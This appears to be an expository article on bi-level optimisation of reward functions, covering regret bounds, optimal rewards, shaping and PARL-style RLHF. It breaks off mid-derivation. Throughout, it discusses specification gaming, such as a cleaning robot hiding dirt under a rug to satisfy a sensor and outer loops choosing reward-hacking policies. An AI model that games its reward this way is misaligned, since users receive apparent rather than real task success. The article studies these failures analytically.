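# Bi-level optimisation of a reward function against a user's true goal: what the inner and outer loops can and cannot guarantee

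## The two loops, the user's goal and the gaps between them

Bi-level optimisation of a reward function trains an artificial agent using one optimisation process inside another. The inner loop trains the agent to earn as much reward as possible under a fixed reward rule. The outer loop changes the rule, checks how the retrained agent behaves, and keeps the changes that improve its behaviour. An engineer who watches a robot, rewrites its reward and trains it again is running the outer loop by hand. An algorithm can also run it, over many candidate rewards. In both cases, the aim is an agent that does what its user wants. How far the two loops can achieve this is partly a mathematical question.

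The two loops are used because good rewards are hard to write down. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes, and if it is rewarded for each mess it cleans, it can make more messes. If a designer notices that good cleaning uses up bleach and rewards the use of bleach, the robot can pour the bleach down the drain. An outer loop can fix such problems by changing any reward that produces bad behaviour, but only if the person or program running the loop can recognise bad behaviour.

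### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for problems that require a sequence of decisions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the standard setup in detail. An agent interacts with an environment step by step, and at each step the environment is in some state. For a cleaning robot, the state might record its position, which tiles are dirty and whether it is carrying anything. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The reward function determines this number. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which gives, for each state, either an action or a probability for every possible action. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights.

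States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Ding (2026) writes in *Reinforcement Learning* that the framework is appealing because a designer specifies what the agent should achieve and leaves open how it should behave.

A policy earns rewards over many steps, so training needs a single number to push up. The usual choice is the expected discounted return:

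J(π) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. Discounting favours earlier rewards over later ones and, as *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) notes, keeps the total finite. If no single reward exceeds 1, the return at γ = 0.9 cannot exceed 10 however long the robot runs.

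Designers usually use the same reward function to measure how good an agent is and to guide its learning. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, argued for separating these two roles. A designer who wants a chess program to win could reward it only for winning, but that feedback comes once a game and is hard to learn from. Rewarding the capture of the opposing queen gives more frequent guidance, even though capturing queens is not the designer's goal. Separating the roles creates a bi-level problem, in which the designer can choose the guiding reward by how well the resulting agent scores on the measuring reward.

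### The bi-level program

Let φ stand for the adjustable parameters of the reward function. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, give a simple case: the reward is a weighted mixture of a primary reward, which records whether the agent did the task, and an auxiliary reward that contains the designer's hints, and φ includes the weights. Let π(φ) be the policy that the inner loop returns after training on the reward with parameters φ. The program is then:

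choose φ to maximise Û(π(φ)), where π(φ) is the policy that the inner loop returns for φ.

Û, the outer score, is the measurable quantity the outer loop uses to judge behaviour. It might be a sensor reading, an inspector's rating after a short visit, or the share of test runs that end with a clean floor. The user's goal, U, is how good the policy's behaviour is for the user, including the scratched furniture behind the door and the days when nobody inspects. The inner loop responds only to the reward, and the outer loop responds only to Û. Neither loop uses U, because usually nobody can compute it.

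Work on bi-level methods often assumes that this difference does not exist. Sorg explicitly assumes that designers understand their own preferences, just after describing a designer whose self-driving car drives on the hard shoulder because nobody had told it not to. Gupta and colleagues score policies by their return on the primary reward, so their scores reflect the user's goal only as well as the primary reward does.

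Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a world small enough to compute both quantities. A simulated robot moves about a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells and a bin. A sensor counts the cells that do not read as dirty, while the true measure counts only dirt that reaches the bin. The robot can also drop a rug over dirt, which immediately stops the cell from reading as dirty. Osei first wrote two policies by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. The policy that hides dirt finished with an average sensor reading of 24.0 and a true score of 0, and the policy that carries dirt to the bin finished with 23.9 and 3.6. Osei then trained a neural network on the sensor reward, and it reached 23 on the sensor and 0 on the true measure. For a second network, Osei added a penalty for covering dirt or still holding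 it at the end, and mixed in demonstrations of proper cleaning. That network also reached 23 on the sensor, with a true score of 2 out of a possible 4. An outer loop that took the final sensor reading as Û would therefore not have ranked the second reward above the first.

The same form covers reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward to people's judgements and trains a policy on it. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) puts the reward's parameters in the outer loop and the policy's in the inner loop. The outer objective measures how well the reward predicts which of two stretches of behaviour people prefer, so it depends on the reward directly as well as on the policy.

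In the textbook definition, π(φ) is a policy that earns the highest possible return for the reward φ. Real training stops early, settles on mediocre solutions and varies with the random seed, so Gupta and colleagues instead define π(φ) as the output of a particular learning algorithm, good or bad. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) averages the outer score over all the randomness of a training run. Scoring the policy that training actually produces accounts for the inner loop's imperfections. If a reward looks ideal on paper but the algorithm learns badly from it, the resulting policy scores badly and the outer loop passes over that reward. The score only accounts for imperfections that show up under the test conditions, so a network that has memorised the way to the bin on the test layout scores the same as one that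 has learned to find bins.

### When one reward has several best policies

Another problem with the textbook version is that the optimal policy may not be unique. Two policies can both earn the highest return on a reward when only one of them serves the user, and then the program has no definite answer.

*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) treats reward design as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a reward and a follower responds with a policy that is optimal for it. In one example, the follower crosses a small grid towards one of two goals, worth 3 and 2. The leader can place up to 1 unit of extra reward on a square on the way to the lesser goal, and gains 1 if the follower passes through it. If the leader adds less than the full unit, the follower always goes to the bigger goal. If the leader adds the full unit, both routes give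 the follower 3, and the leader gains either 1 or 0 depending on how the follower breaks the tie. The paper calls these the optimistic and pessimistic values of the same reward.

With a slightly larger budget, the leader could place 1.1 units and remove the tie. Their remedy is essentially to choose a reward with some margin, so that small changes to it do not change the follower's best response. They prove that such a reward exists whenever the leader could reach the best payoff without exhausting the budget if ties went the leader's way. The follower's best response need not be unique under such a reward. In a variant of the grid with one fewer obstacle, two routes pass the same rewards whatever the leader does, so the follower stays indifferent between them, but this tie is harmless because both routes serve the leader equally.

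Other ties can be harmful, and they come from the form of Markov rewards. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a set of policies can be the complete set of optimal policies for some reward only if it contains every policy that picks, in each state, from a fixed list of good actions. Suppose a user is happy for a robot to walk always north or always east, but not to zigzag. Any reward that makes both straight walks optimal also makes the zigzag optimal, because each of its steps is one that a straight walk would take. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a tiny environment with four policies, three good and one bad, in which every reward that makes the good policies optimal also makes the bad one optimal. A suitable reward does exist if the good policies may differ in value, so long as each beats the bad one.

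Theorists have usually assumed this problem away or limited its scope. According to Saxena and colleagues, an earlier RLHF method called PARL requires each reward to have a single best policy. Their own analysis requires only that the best policy the algorithm has found is isolated from its neighbours and shifts smoothly as φ changes. Saxena and Aggarwal define π(φ) by the algorithm's output. This resolves the problem formally, because an average over training runs is a definite number, but two runs on the same reward can still produce different behaviour. A user who picks a reward and then trains a new policy on it may therefore get one that the outer loop never scored.

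### A bound on the loss

Suppose now that π(φ) is definite. How much can the user lose because the outer loop maximises Û and not U? An elementary argument gives an answer from two quantities. Let ε be the largest difference between U and Û over every policy that some available reward induces. Let δ be the amount by which the outer search falls short of the best score it could have found. Call the reward it settles on φ̂, and let φ* be the available reward whose policy is best for the user. Then:

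- U(π(φ̂)) ≥ Û(π(φ̂)) − ε, because the score overstates the chosen policy by at most ε;
- Û(π(φ̂)) ≥ Û(π(φ*)) − δ, because the search misses the top score by at most δ;
- Û(π(φ*)) ≥ U(π(φ*)) − ε, because the score understates the best policy by at most ε.

Chaining the three lines gives U(π(φ̂)) ≥ U(π(φ*)) − (2ε + δ), so the regret, meaning the user's loss compared with the best available reward, is at most 2ε + δ.

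The factor of 2 in the bound is necessary. If two policies are worth 2ε and 0 to the user but both score ε, the outer loop may choose the worse one and lose the full 2ε. The actual loss can also be much smaller than the bound. A score that overstates every policy's value by 100 has ε = 100 but causes no loss, because it still ranks the policies correctly.

This condition is demanding because it must hold for every policy that the rewards in the search can produce. A score that is accurate on average, or on the sort of behaviour people have already seen, can still have a very large ε if one of those rewards produces a strange policy whose score is far off.

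The δ term is also more of a problem than it looks, because the newest theory of bi-level reinforcement learning does not bound it. *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) proves that its method drives the expected squared gradient of the outer objective down to a chosen tolerance, with a number of samples that grows roughly as the inverse square of that tolerance. A small gradient means that small changes to the reward no longer help much, which is true at the highest peak but also at a lower peak or on a plateau. Saxena and Aggarwal likewise state two separate accuracies, one for how nearly the inner policy maximises its reward and one for how nearly the outer gradient vanishes. Neither is δ, and halving both errors multiplies the number of samples in their bound by about 256.

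### Two gaps outside the search

The bound compares the chosen reward only with the best one available, so it does not account for policies that no available reward would produce. If κ is the difference in U between the best possible policy and the best policy the search could have induced, the user's total loss is at most κ + 2ε + δ.

Part of κ comes from the reward family. If no term in the reward depends on noise, no setting of φ will teach the robot to vacuum quietly. Another part comes from an inner loop that cannot learn the best behaviour from any of the available rewards. Markov rewards are also limited in which policies they can single out. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* points out that none makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy. In principle, a Markov reward can single out any one policy that always takes the same action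 in a given state, by giving 0 for that action and −1 for any other. But writing this reward requires knowing the right action in every state, and a designer who knew that would have little need to search for a reward.

The error ε includes the gap between training and deployment. The user cares about U in actual use, while the outer loop computes Û on test runs. These differ by at most ε₀ + η, where ε₀ is the most the score misjudges behaviour on the test runs and η is the most the value of that behaviour changes between test and use. The bound becomes 2(ε₀ + η) + δ. Better sensors and more careful inspectors reduce ε₀ but not η. Even in a toy world, η is easily left unmeasured. In the penalised robot experiment, Osei trained and tested each network on one fixed layout and makes no claim about any other.

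### A wider search with a worse result

A larger family of rewards can only reduce κ or leave it unchanged, but searching more widely also has a drawback, which an example with invented numbers illustrates. A cleaning robot has three candidate rewards, each of which induces one policy.

| Policy | What the robot does | U | Û | Û − U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cleans the rooms | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| B | Cleans only what the inspector looks at | 4 | 8 | +4 |
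| C | Hides the dirt and ruins the floor under it | −5 | 12 | +17 |

Suppose the outer loop searches the first two rewards and finds the best score exactly, so that δ = 0. It picks A, with a score of 9. The largest error, ε, is 4, so the bound allows a regret of up to 8, and the actual regret is 0. Now add the third reward. The outer loop picks C, with a score of 12, and the value to the user falls from 10 to −5. The regret is 15, and ε has risen from 4 to 17. Both loops still worked correctly. The inner loop trained each policy as before, and the outer loop found the true maximum of its score. Anyone tracking the search by its score would have seen an improvement from 9 to 12.

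This could not happen if Û equalled U, because the best of three options is never worse than the best of two. Sorg's basic guarantee uses the same logic. The optimal reward does at least as well as the designer's own reward, provided the search includes the designer's reward and evaluates policies by the designer's real objective.

The direction of the error matters as much as its size. If the score had rated C at −22, ε would still be 17, but the outer loop would have chosen A at no loss. In *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) prove a sharper bound that accounts for direction. For an exact search, it amounts to a regret of at most the true value of the best option, minus the highest score, plus the largest overestimate. With all three rewards that gives 10 − 12 + 17 = 15, which is exactly what the user lost, whereas the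 2ε bound gives 34. Underestimates do harm only when they affect all the good options, but a single large overestimate is enough to cause a large regret. A search for the highest score tends to find such overestimates, an effect that decision theorists call the optimizer's curse. Buckman and colleagues recommend pessimism, which here means subtracting from each score an allowance for how wrong it could be. This would have saved the user only if someone had suspected the score of policy C in particular.

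### Five responses

Researchers have drawn five conclusions from this structure. One is that a designer should choose rewards only by the behaviour they produce in the learner at hand, however odd the best-scoring reward looks. A second group, working on human feedback, solves for reward and policy together, because each change of policy changes the behaviour that people judge. They adjust the reward with a hypergradient, the gradient of the outer score that accounts for how the trained policy responds to changes in the reward. Sceptics argue that any Û is a proxy that strong optimisation will exploit, and they can cite theorems such as those in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) on when a proxy and a true reward rank two policies in opposite orders. Others worry more about the policy than the reward, since a network that scored well on a good reward throughout training may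 competently pursue something else in new conditions. A fifth group wants the agent to treat its reward as evidence of what the designer wanted and to remain unsure of the rest.

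## The case for choosing rewards by the behaviour they produce

A designer who judges a reward only by the behaviour it produces has no reason to make the reward resemble the goal. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, object to the usual practice of giving the agent the designer's goal as its reward. They treat the reward as a component of the agent that the designer can set to whatever makes the agent behave best, like its learning rate or the number of steps it plans ahead. The goal would work as the reward for a perfect agent. Real agents have too little memory, time or computing power to find the best behaviour, and a different reward can help them behave better despite these limits.

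### The optimal reward problem

A year earlier, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, had stated this view as a search problem. It starts from an agent with a fixed learning algorithm, a set R of rewards that the agent can use, a range of environments, and a fitness function F that gives a number to the agent's whole history. The optimal reward is then:

r* = the reward r in R with the highest expected value of F(h),

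where h is the history that results when the agent learns from r in a randomly chosen environment. In the bi-level program, expected fitness plays the part of the outer score Û. The one change is that F covers the agent's whole life, including its early mistakes, whereas Û(π(φ)) covers only the policy that training returns. Under F, a reward that teaches a decent policy quickly can beat one that teaches an excellent policy too late.

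The word "fitness" comes from an evolutionary view of the problem. Natural selection is the outer loop, and it favours animals that leave more descendants. Learning within a lifetime is the inner loop, and it is driven by hunger, pain and pleasure. To explain why animals value things other than descendants, Singh, Lewis and colleagues quote an argument by Samuelson and Swinkels in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. An agent that fully understood the world would do best by valuing descendants alone, but one without that understanding does better if it also values intermediate things, such as eating. The same applies to curiosity and play, though their link to reproduction is less direct.

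### Two limited agents

Singh, Lewis and Barto tested the idea in a simulated six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating adds one point of fitness and leaves the agent full for one step. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. The corners that hold food and water change between lifetimes. The agent used Q-learning, which estimates the return that follows each action in each state (the Q-value) and updates its estimates after every step. The researchers tried 3,240 rewards, each of which assigned numbers to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and gave each agent a lifetime of 75,000 steps.

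Many of these rewards produced higher fitness than any reward based on eating alone. The best one gave the agent 1.0 or 0.5 on the rare steps when it was not hungry, -0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty, and -0.05 when it was both. The extra 0.04 penalised thirst, even though the fitness function does not include thirst. Every reward that beat the eating-only rewards included such a penalty, but some rewards penalised thirst so heavily that the agents did not eat often enough.

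Even among the eating-only rewards, those that were positive for eating and zero otherwise did very poorly, while the best did better. Eating-only rewards all have the same optimal policies, as long as being full is rewarded more than being hungry. Singh and colleagues suggest that the difference in performance came from the Q-values, which started close to zero. If every hungry step gives a small negative reward, actions the agent has tried look worse than actions it has not, so it explores. An outer loop that scores behaviour detects this effect, which an analysis of optimal policies would miss.

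Sorg and colleagues give a starker example. A simulated bird lives in a three-by-three grid made of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird cannot see a worm before reaching it and does not remember which corridors it has checked. It plans with a model of the world that it learns from experience, and that model rests on the false assumption that the bird's current observation fully describes the state.

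With the goal as its reward, the planning bird ate fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps (0.0000086 per step), while a bird that moved at random ate about 1,200. The planning bird did badly because its model predicted food where it had eaten before, although a new worm never appears where the last one was. The researchers then searched over rewards with two terms, one for eating and one for taking an action that the bird had not taken recently from its current position. The best reward gave eating a weight of 0.147 and the second term a weight of 0.989. With this reward the bird ate about 14,900 worms. An agent that kept track of the corridors it had checked, and so lacked the bird's limitation, ate about 23,100.

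### When the goal is among the candidates

Sorg's guarantee, that the best reward does at least as well as the goal when the goal is one of the candidates, fits on one line. Write Û(r) for the expected score of the agent that learns from reward r, and g for the reward that equals the goal. If g belongs to R, then

Û(r*) ≥ Û(g).

This inclusion argument needs no assumption about the agent or the environment.

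It does assume that the search finds the maximum. A search that estimates scores from a few noisy runs may pick a reward that scored well by luck. In another experiment with the bird, Sorg and colleagues guarded against this by choosing rewards on runs of 10,000 steps and then rescoring the chosen ones over 200 runs of 200,000 steps.

The inequality also allows the gain to be zero. An unlimited agent with the goal as its reward already behaves as well as possible, so no other reward can improve its behaviour. The same experiment shows this limit when the bird can see the worm but can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Reaching the farthest worm took eight steps. A bird that planned no steps ahead acted at random under any reward, and for a bird that planned eight or more, the goal was the best reward. Between these extremes, rewarding neglected actions helped a great deal, in some cases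 as much as planning two steps further.

The guarantee also does not extend to environments outside the search. Sorg and colleagues ran a small test of this on two new grids. One had a dark room where the agent could not tell two positions apart, and the other had a fan that blew the agent away from the food. In both, the best rewards penalised places where the agent's model made large errors, so the agent walked around the obstacle. With the reward tuned for the dark room, the agent ate 0.0782 worms per step in the windy grid, close to the 0.0806 it ate with the reward tuned for that grid and far above the 0.0335 it ate with the goal as its reward. The researchers call the result preliminary, and the same remedy works in both grids. A reward can carry over to a new environment when it corrects a weakness the agent still has there, but the inclusion argument does not guarantee that it will.

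### Counting the cost of the search

Trying thousands of rewards takes computing time that the designer could have spent on making the agent plan further ahead. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) therefore distinguish weak from strong mitigation. A reward achieves weak mitigation if the agent scores higher with it than with the goal, however much computing time the search for it took. Strong mitigation means that, given the same total computing time, an agent that spends part of it searching for a reward outscores one that spends all of it pursuing the goal.

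For strong mitigation, let θ stand for the agent's settings, such as its planning depth, and let τ be the computing time allowed per decision. The comparison is:

best score of (reward search + agent with settings θ), total cost ≤ τ
> best score of (agent with settings θ alone), cost ≤ τ.

Each side of the comparison can have its own θ, so a shallow planner with a learned reward is compared with the deepest planner that the same budget allows.

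The researchers built agents with two parts. A "critic" chooses a reward and revises it based on how the designer's score changes, while an "actor" plans with the current reward. In a small foraging grid, this combination did better than planning alone when the agent had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, it was better to use all of it for planning, and a planner that looked 11 steps ahead acted optimally without the critic.

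They found the same advantage in the board game Othello, where the learned reward assigned a value to holding each square. At the deepest setting, learning the reward nearly doubled the time per move, but the reward-learning agents still played better at equal computing time. In a simulated taxi task, a critic that looked for one reward to use throughout did badly, because no single candidate was much use for the whole trip. A critic that chose a reward for each situation did well when the actor had an accurate model of the world, but not when the actor had to learn one.

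The case for searching for a reward is strongest when the agent has a tight budget, or when the designer can find a reward once and use it for a long time. Bratman and colleagues mention such reuse as one way weak mitigation could be useful in practice.

### Shaping without an outer loop

Reward shaping is an older technique that avoids the search. It adds hints to a reward to speed up learning, but careless hints can change which policy is best. In a grid example from Gupta and colleagues, the agent gets 100 for reaching a corner and a hint of 50 each time it enters the centre. The hint marks progress towards the corner, but the agent can collect more reward by going in and out of the centre.

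Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of hint that cannot do this. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for each state that says how promising it is, and the agent receives an extra reward for moving from state s to state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole run, the extra rewards add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

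Every term cancels except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The hints therefore change the return of every policy by the same amount, and the best policies stay the same. If the centre of the grid has a potential of 50 and every other state has 0, entering the centre adds 50γ to the reward. Leaving one step later subtracts 50, which discounting reduces to 50γ, so a round trip adds nothing to the return.

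Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that any other kind of change, apart from rescaling the reward, can make a bad policy optimal in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

The guarantee is easy to obtain, but it concerns optimal policies, which a limited agent may never reach. The bird in the corridors needed a reward that permanently changed what it tried to do, and potential-based hints cannot provide that. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these hints makes the same updates as one without them whose initial Q-values are shifted by the potential. The hints therefore act only as a change in starting values, which further learning can erase.

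Singh and colleagues describe an agent that can open boxes throughout its life but finds food in them only in the second half. The best reward in their search penalised opening a box while hungry slightly less than being hungry otherwise, so the agent kept practising and could eat as soon as food appeared. A head start from a shaping hint would have helped only if its effect had lasted through the 10,000 steps without food.

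Gupta and colleagues prove that potential-based hints leave the average update in policy-gradient methods unchanged and can make individual updates noisier. The original guarantee also covers only potentials that depend on the state, so a designer cannot rely on it for advice about actions, such as "brake here".

### Learning how much weight to give a hint

Bi-level methods let the designer offer any hint and leave the outer loop to decide how much it should count. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, call their version BiPaRS. The inner loop trains the policy on

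r(s, a) + z(s, a) · f(s, a),

where r is the true reward, f is the designer's hint and z is a learned weight that can differ between states and actions. The outer loop adjusts z to raise the return on r alone. If z is 0 the hint disappears, and if z is negative it becomes its opposite.

To adjust z, the outer loop needs an estimate of how changing the weights would change the trained policy. Hu and colleagues propose three ways to get one. The simplest feeds the weights into the policy network as an extra input, so that their effect is easy to compute. The second uses calculus to work out how each weight affected the latest policy update, which depended on the weighted hints. The algorithm then checks whether the new policy favours actions with a high true return, and raises or lowers the weights accordingly. The third also includes the effects carried forward from all earlier updates.

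The researchers tested BiPaRS on cart-pole, a task in which the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. They gave it a harmful hint, a penalty whenever the pole moved closer to vertical. Adding the hint directly to the reward kept performance low throughout training. In the version with continuous forces, the two BiPaRS methods that track policy updates reached about 180 steps, close to what the same learner reached without the hint. The simplest BiPaRS method reached 130. The average weights on the hint became negative, which turned the penalty into a reward. New policies trained from scratch with these weights learned faster and ended up better than those trained with no hint.

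When the hint was right everywhere or wrong everywhere, using a single weight for all states led to faster learning and better performance than the full method, which lets the weight vary by state. The full method did better when the hint was right for a pole leaning one way and wrong for a pole leaning the other.

Gupta and colleagues let the outer loop change more of the reward. Their behaviour alignment reward is

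φ₁(s, a) + φ₂ · (primary reward) + φ₃ · (hint),

where φ₁ is a learned function of its own. With the primary reward as its score, the outer loop can drop a bad hint by setting φ₃ to 0. Dropping every hint would often be an acceptable solution too, since a perfect learner needs only the primary reward. To favour rewards that give quick guidance, the method also learns the discount factor used in training and penalises large values of it. A policy that does well with a small discount factor must be getting useful feedback early.

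The paper compared this method with adding the hint directly and with using the hint as a potential. In CartPole, the hint rewarded agreement with either a good or a bad known policy. In MountainCar, where a weak car has to build momentum to climb a hill, it rewarded either a good known strategy or high speed. Higher scores are better.

| Task and hint | Behaviour alignment reward | Hint added directly | Hint used as a potential |
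|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, good policy | 487.2 | 498.9 | 8.98 |
| CartPole, bad policy | 475.5 | 9.04 | 500 |
| MountainCar, good strategy | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| MountainCar, high speed | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.00 |

The learned reward was the only one that did well in every row, though it fell slightly short of the best score in CartPole when the hint was good. The last column is not a fair test of Ng and colleagues' theorem, because these hints depend on actions. An agent that follows a good hint at every step receives γ times the bonus, minus the bonus, which is negative, so the hint discourages the behaviour it should encourage. With a bad hint, the same effect can help the agent, which may explain the score of 500. In the grid with the tempting centre, the outer loop learned to penalise entering the centre.

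### Errors in the hint and errors in the score

These results support a claim of robustness only to errors in the hint, as judged by the primary reward. Gupta and colleagues call a hint misspecified if a policy that is optimal for the primary reward plus the hint may not be optimal for the primary reward alone. If the primary reward leaves out something the user cares about, a hint that supplies the missing part can therefore count as misspecified, and removing that hint can improve the outer loop's objective.

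An experiment by Hu and colleagues shows how this could happen. They trained simulated robots with a hint that favoured low average torque at the joints. Earlier researchers had used the same limit as a safety constraint, but Hu and colleagues explicitly set that purpose aside and judged the robots only by the standard reward for each task. On two of the five robots, their method raised the torque. By the standard reward this was a success, because the hint had been limiting the robots' performance. If a user had needed the torque limit to protect the motors, the same change would have been a failure, even though the outer score would still have gone up.

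The same could happen to the penalty for covering dirt in Osei's cleaning world, since that penalty did not raise the sensor reading. If it slowed learning even slightly, an outer loop that scored by the sensor would reduce its weight, and a method that allows negative weights could end up rewarding the robot for covering dirt with the rug.

The inclusion argument has the same gap, because g is only the goal as the designer wrote it down. When the written goal is wrong, helping a limited agent can hurt the user. A robot that learns poorly from the sensor may never discover the rug. A bonus for neglected actions, like the one that saved the bird, makes the robot more likely to try the rug and find that the sensor reading improves. The search would then have overcome the limitation that was protecting the user. Language models can now write candidate rewards for such a search, but it still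 needs a score to choose among them. Inverse reward design avoids assuming that the written goal is correct by treating the written reward as evidence about the true goal.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Even if the outer loop scores behaviour perfectly, the search can fail because no reward in the family produces the right behaviour. Abel and colleagues treat the goal as separate from the reward and ask which goals a Markov reward can express. They consider three kinds of goal: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of the paths an agent might take. For each kind, they prove that some environments have goals that no Markov reward can express.

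One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one state. For instance, a robot might visit two doors and have to leave one open and the other shut, where the user does not mind which. The robot's state records only which door it is at. As with the straight walks and the zigzag, any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes it optimal to leave both doors open or both shut.

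A longer memory solves the problem, because if the state also records what the robot did at the first door, a reward can penalise doing the same at the second. The bonus that helped the bird uses memory similarly. It depends on how long ago the bird last took a given action, which its current observation does not include. The optimal reward problem permits rewards of this kind. The learned rewards of Hu and colleagues and of Gupta and colleagues depend only on the current state and action, so Abel and colleagues' limit applies fully to them.

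The problem also arises outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became more varied. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This matters for a designer who wants one reward for many environments, as in the optimal reward problem.

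For small problems, Abel and colleagues' algorithm efficiently tests whether any reward can express a task. Given a full description of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies, it either returns a reward that expresses the task or reports that none exists. A search by score needs neither input, but it cannot show that no suitable reward exists. In the two-door example, it would return whichever reward scored best, and a robot retrained on that reward might leave both doors open.

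## The case for solving reward and policy together from human feedback

The searches described so far scored behaviour with something a computer could calculate, such as worms eaten or the time a pole stayed upright. Often nobody can write down such a score, so designers ask people to compare pieces of behaviour instead. People can only compare what the current policy does, which depends on the current reward, so changing the reward also changes the evidence people use to judge it. In *PARL*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2024) argue that ordinary RLHF ignores this dependence when it updates the reward. They propose solving for the reward and the policy as one bi-level problem.

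### How RLHF turns comparisons into a reward

In RLHF, people usually say which of two runs they prefer rather than rate each one. Chakraborty and colleagues trace this to the idea in economics that people often do not know what they prefer until they see examples to compare.

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, connects such choices to a reward. Let R₀ and R₁ be the total rewards of two runs. The model gives the probability that a person prefers the first run as:

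P(first run preferred) = exp(R₀) / (exp(R₀) + exp(R₁))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two totals. If they are equal, it is 50%. If the first run is ahead by 1, it is 73%, and if the first run is ahead by 3, it is 95%. Adding 10 to both totals doesn't change the probability, so comparisons can show that one run is better than another but not whether either is good.

To fit a reward, an algorithm adjusts the parameters φ to maximise the probability the model gives to people's actual choices. Each choice contributes the logarithm of its probability to the objective, so the fit penalises confident mistakes heavily. For example, if the reward puts the first run ahead by 2, the contribution is −0.13 when the person picks that run and −2.13 when they pick the other.

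RLHF, as Christiano and colleagues described it in 2017, repeats three steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Collect runs from that policy and ask people to compare them in pairs.
3. Fit the reward to the comparisons, then return to step 1.

Many language-model pipelines compare runs (here, answers to prompts) only once, using answers from the model they start with. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, note that the result then depends on how well those answers cover what the trained model will later produce. The cleaning robot can have the same problem. If it has not yet discovered the rug trick, nobody has compared a clean floor with a covered one, and the fitted reward may rate them equally. Repeating step 2 gives people a chance to see the trick and object to it.

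PARL's criticism applies even when designers repeat step 2. In step 3 the algorithm treats the latest comparisons as a fixed dataset, so the update leaves out the reward's effect on them. A different reward would have produced a different policy, which would have produced different runs for people to compare.

### PARL's two-level objective

PARL puts the missing effect into the program:

choose φ to maximise the expected log-probability of people's choices under reward φ, on pairs of runs from π(φ),
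where π(φ) is the policy with the highest expected return under φ.

The reward parameters now affect both how well the reward predicts a given choice and which runs people see. Step 3 of ordinary RLHF accounts only for the first effect. In game theory terms, the reward is the leader and the policy is the follower, although some researchers reverse these roles.

This is one case of a more general framework by Chakraborty and colleagues, which lets the designer use any evaluation of the policy's runs as the outer score. The framework also adds a term that favours some rewards over others from the start. When they apply it to RLHF, they use the prediction of people's choices as the outer score.

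### Deriving the hypergradient

Like BiPaRS, the shaping method from Hu and colleagues, PARL has to calculate how the trained policy would respond to a small change in the reward. It does this using the fact that the inner loop has reached a maximum.

Let θ be the parameters of the policy, V(φ, θ) its expected return under reward φ, and G(φ, θ) the outer score. The inner loop returns θ*(φ), the value of θ that maximises V. By the chain rule, the outer score changes with φ at the rate

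dG/dφ = G_φ + (dθ*/dφ)ᵀ G_θ.

The subscripts denote partial derivatives. G_φ is the effect of changing the reward with the policy fixed, and G_θ is the effect of changing the policy with the reward fixed. The unknown is dθ*/dφ, the policy's response to a change in the reward.

At the inner maximum, small changes to the policy no longer raise its return, so

V_θ(φ, θ*(φ)) = 0.

This holds for every φ, so the left-hand side must stay at zero as φ changes. A change in φ affects V_θ directly, and also indirectly by moving θ*. The two effects must cancel:

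V_θφ + V_θθ · dθ*/dφ = 0.

V_θθ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the return curves around its maximum. If it has an inverse, the response is

dθ*/dφ = −V_θθ⁻¹ V_θφ,

and substituting this into the chain rule gives the hypergradient:

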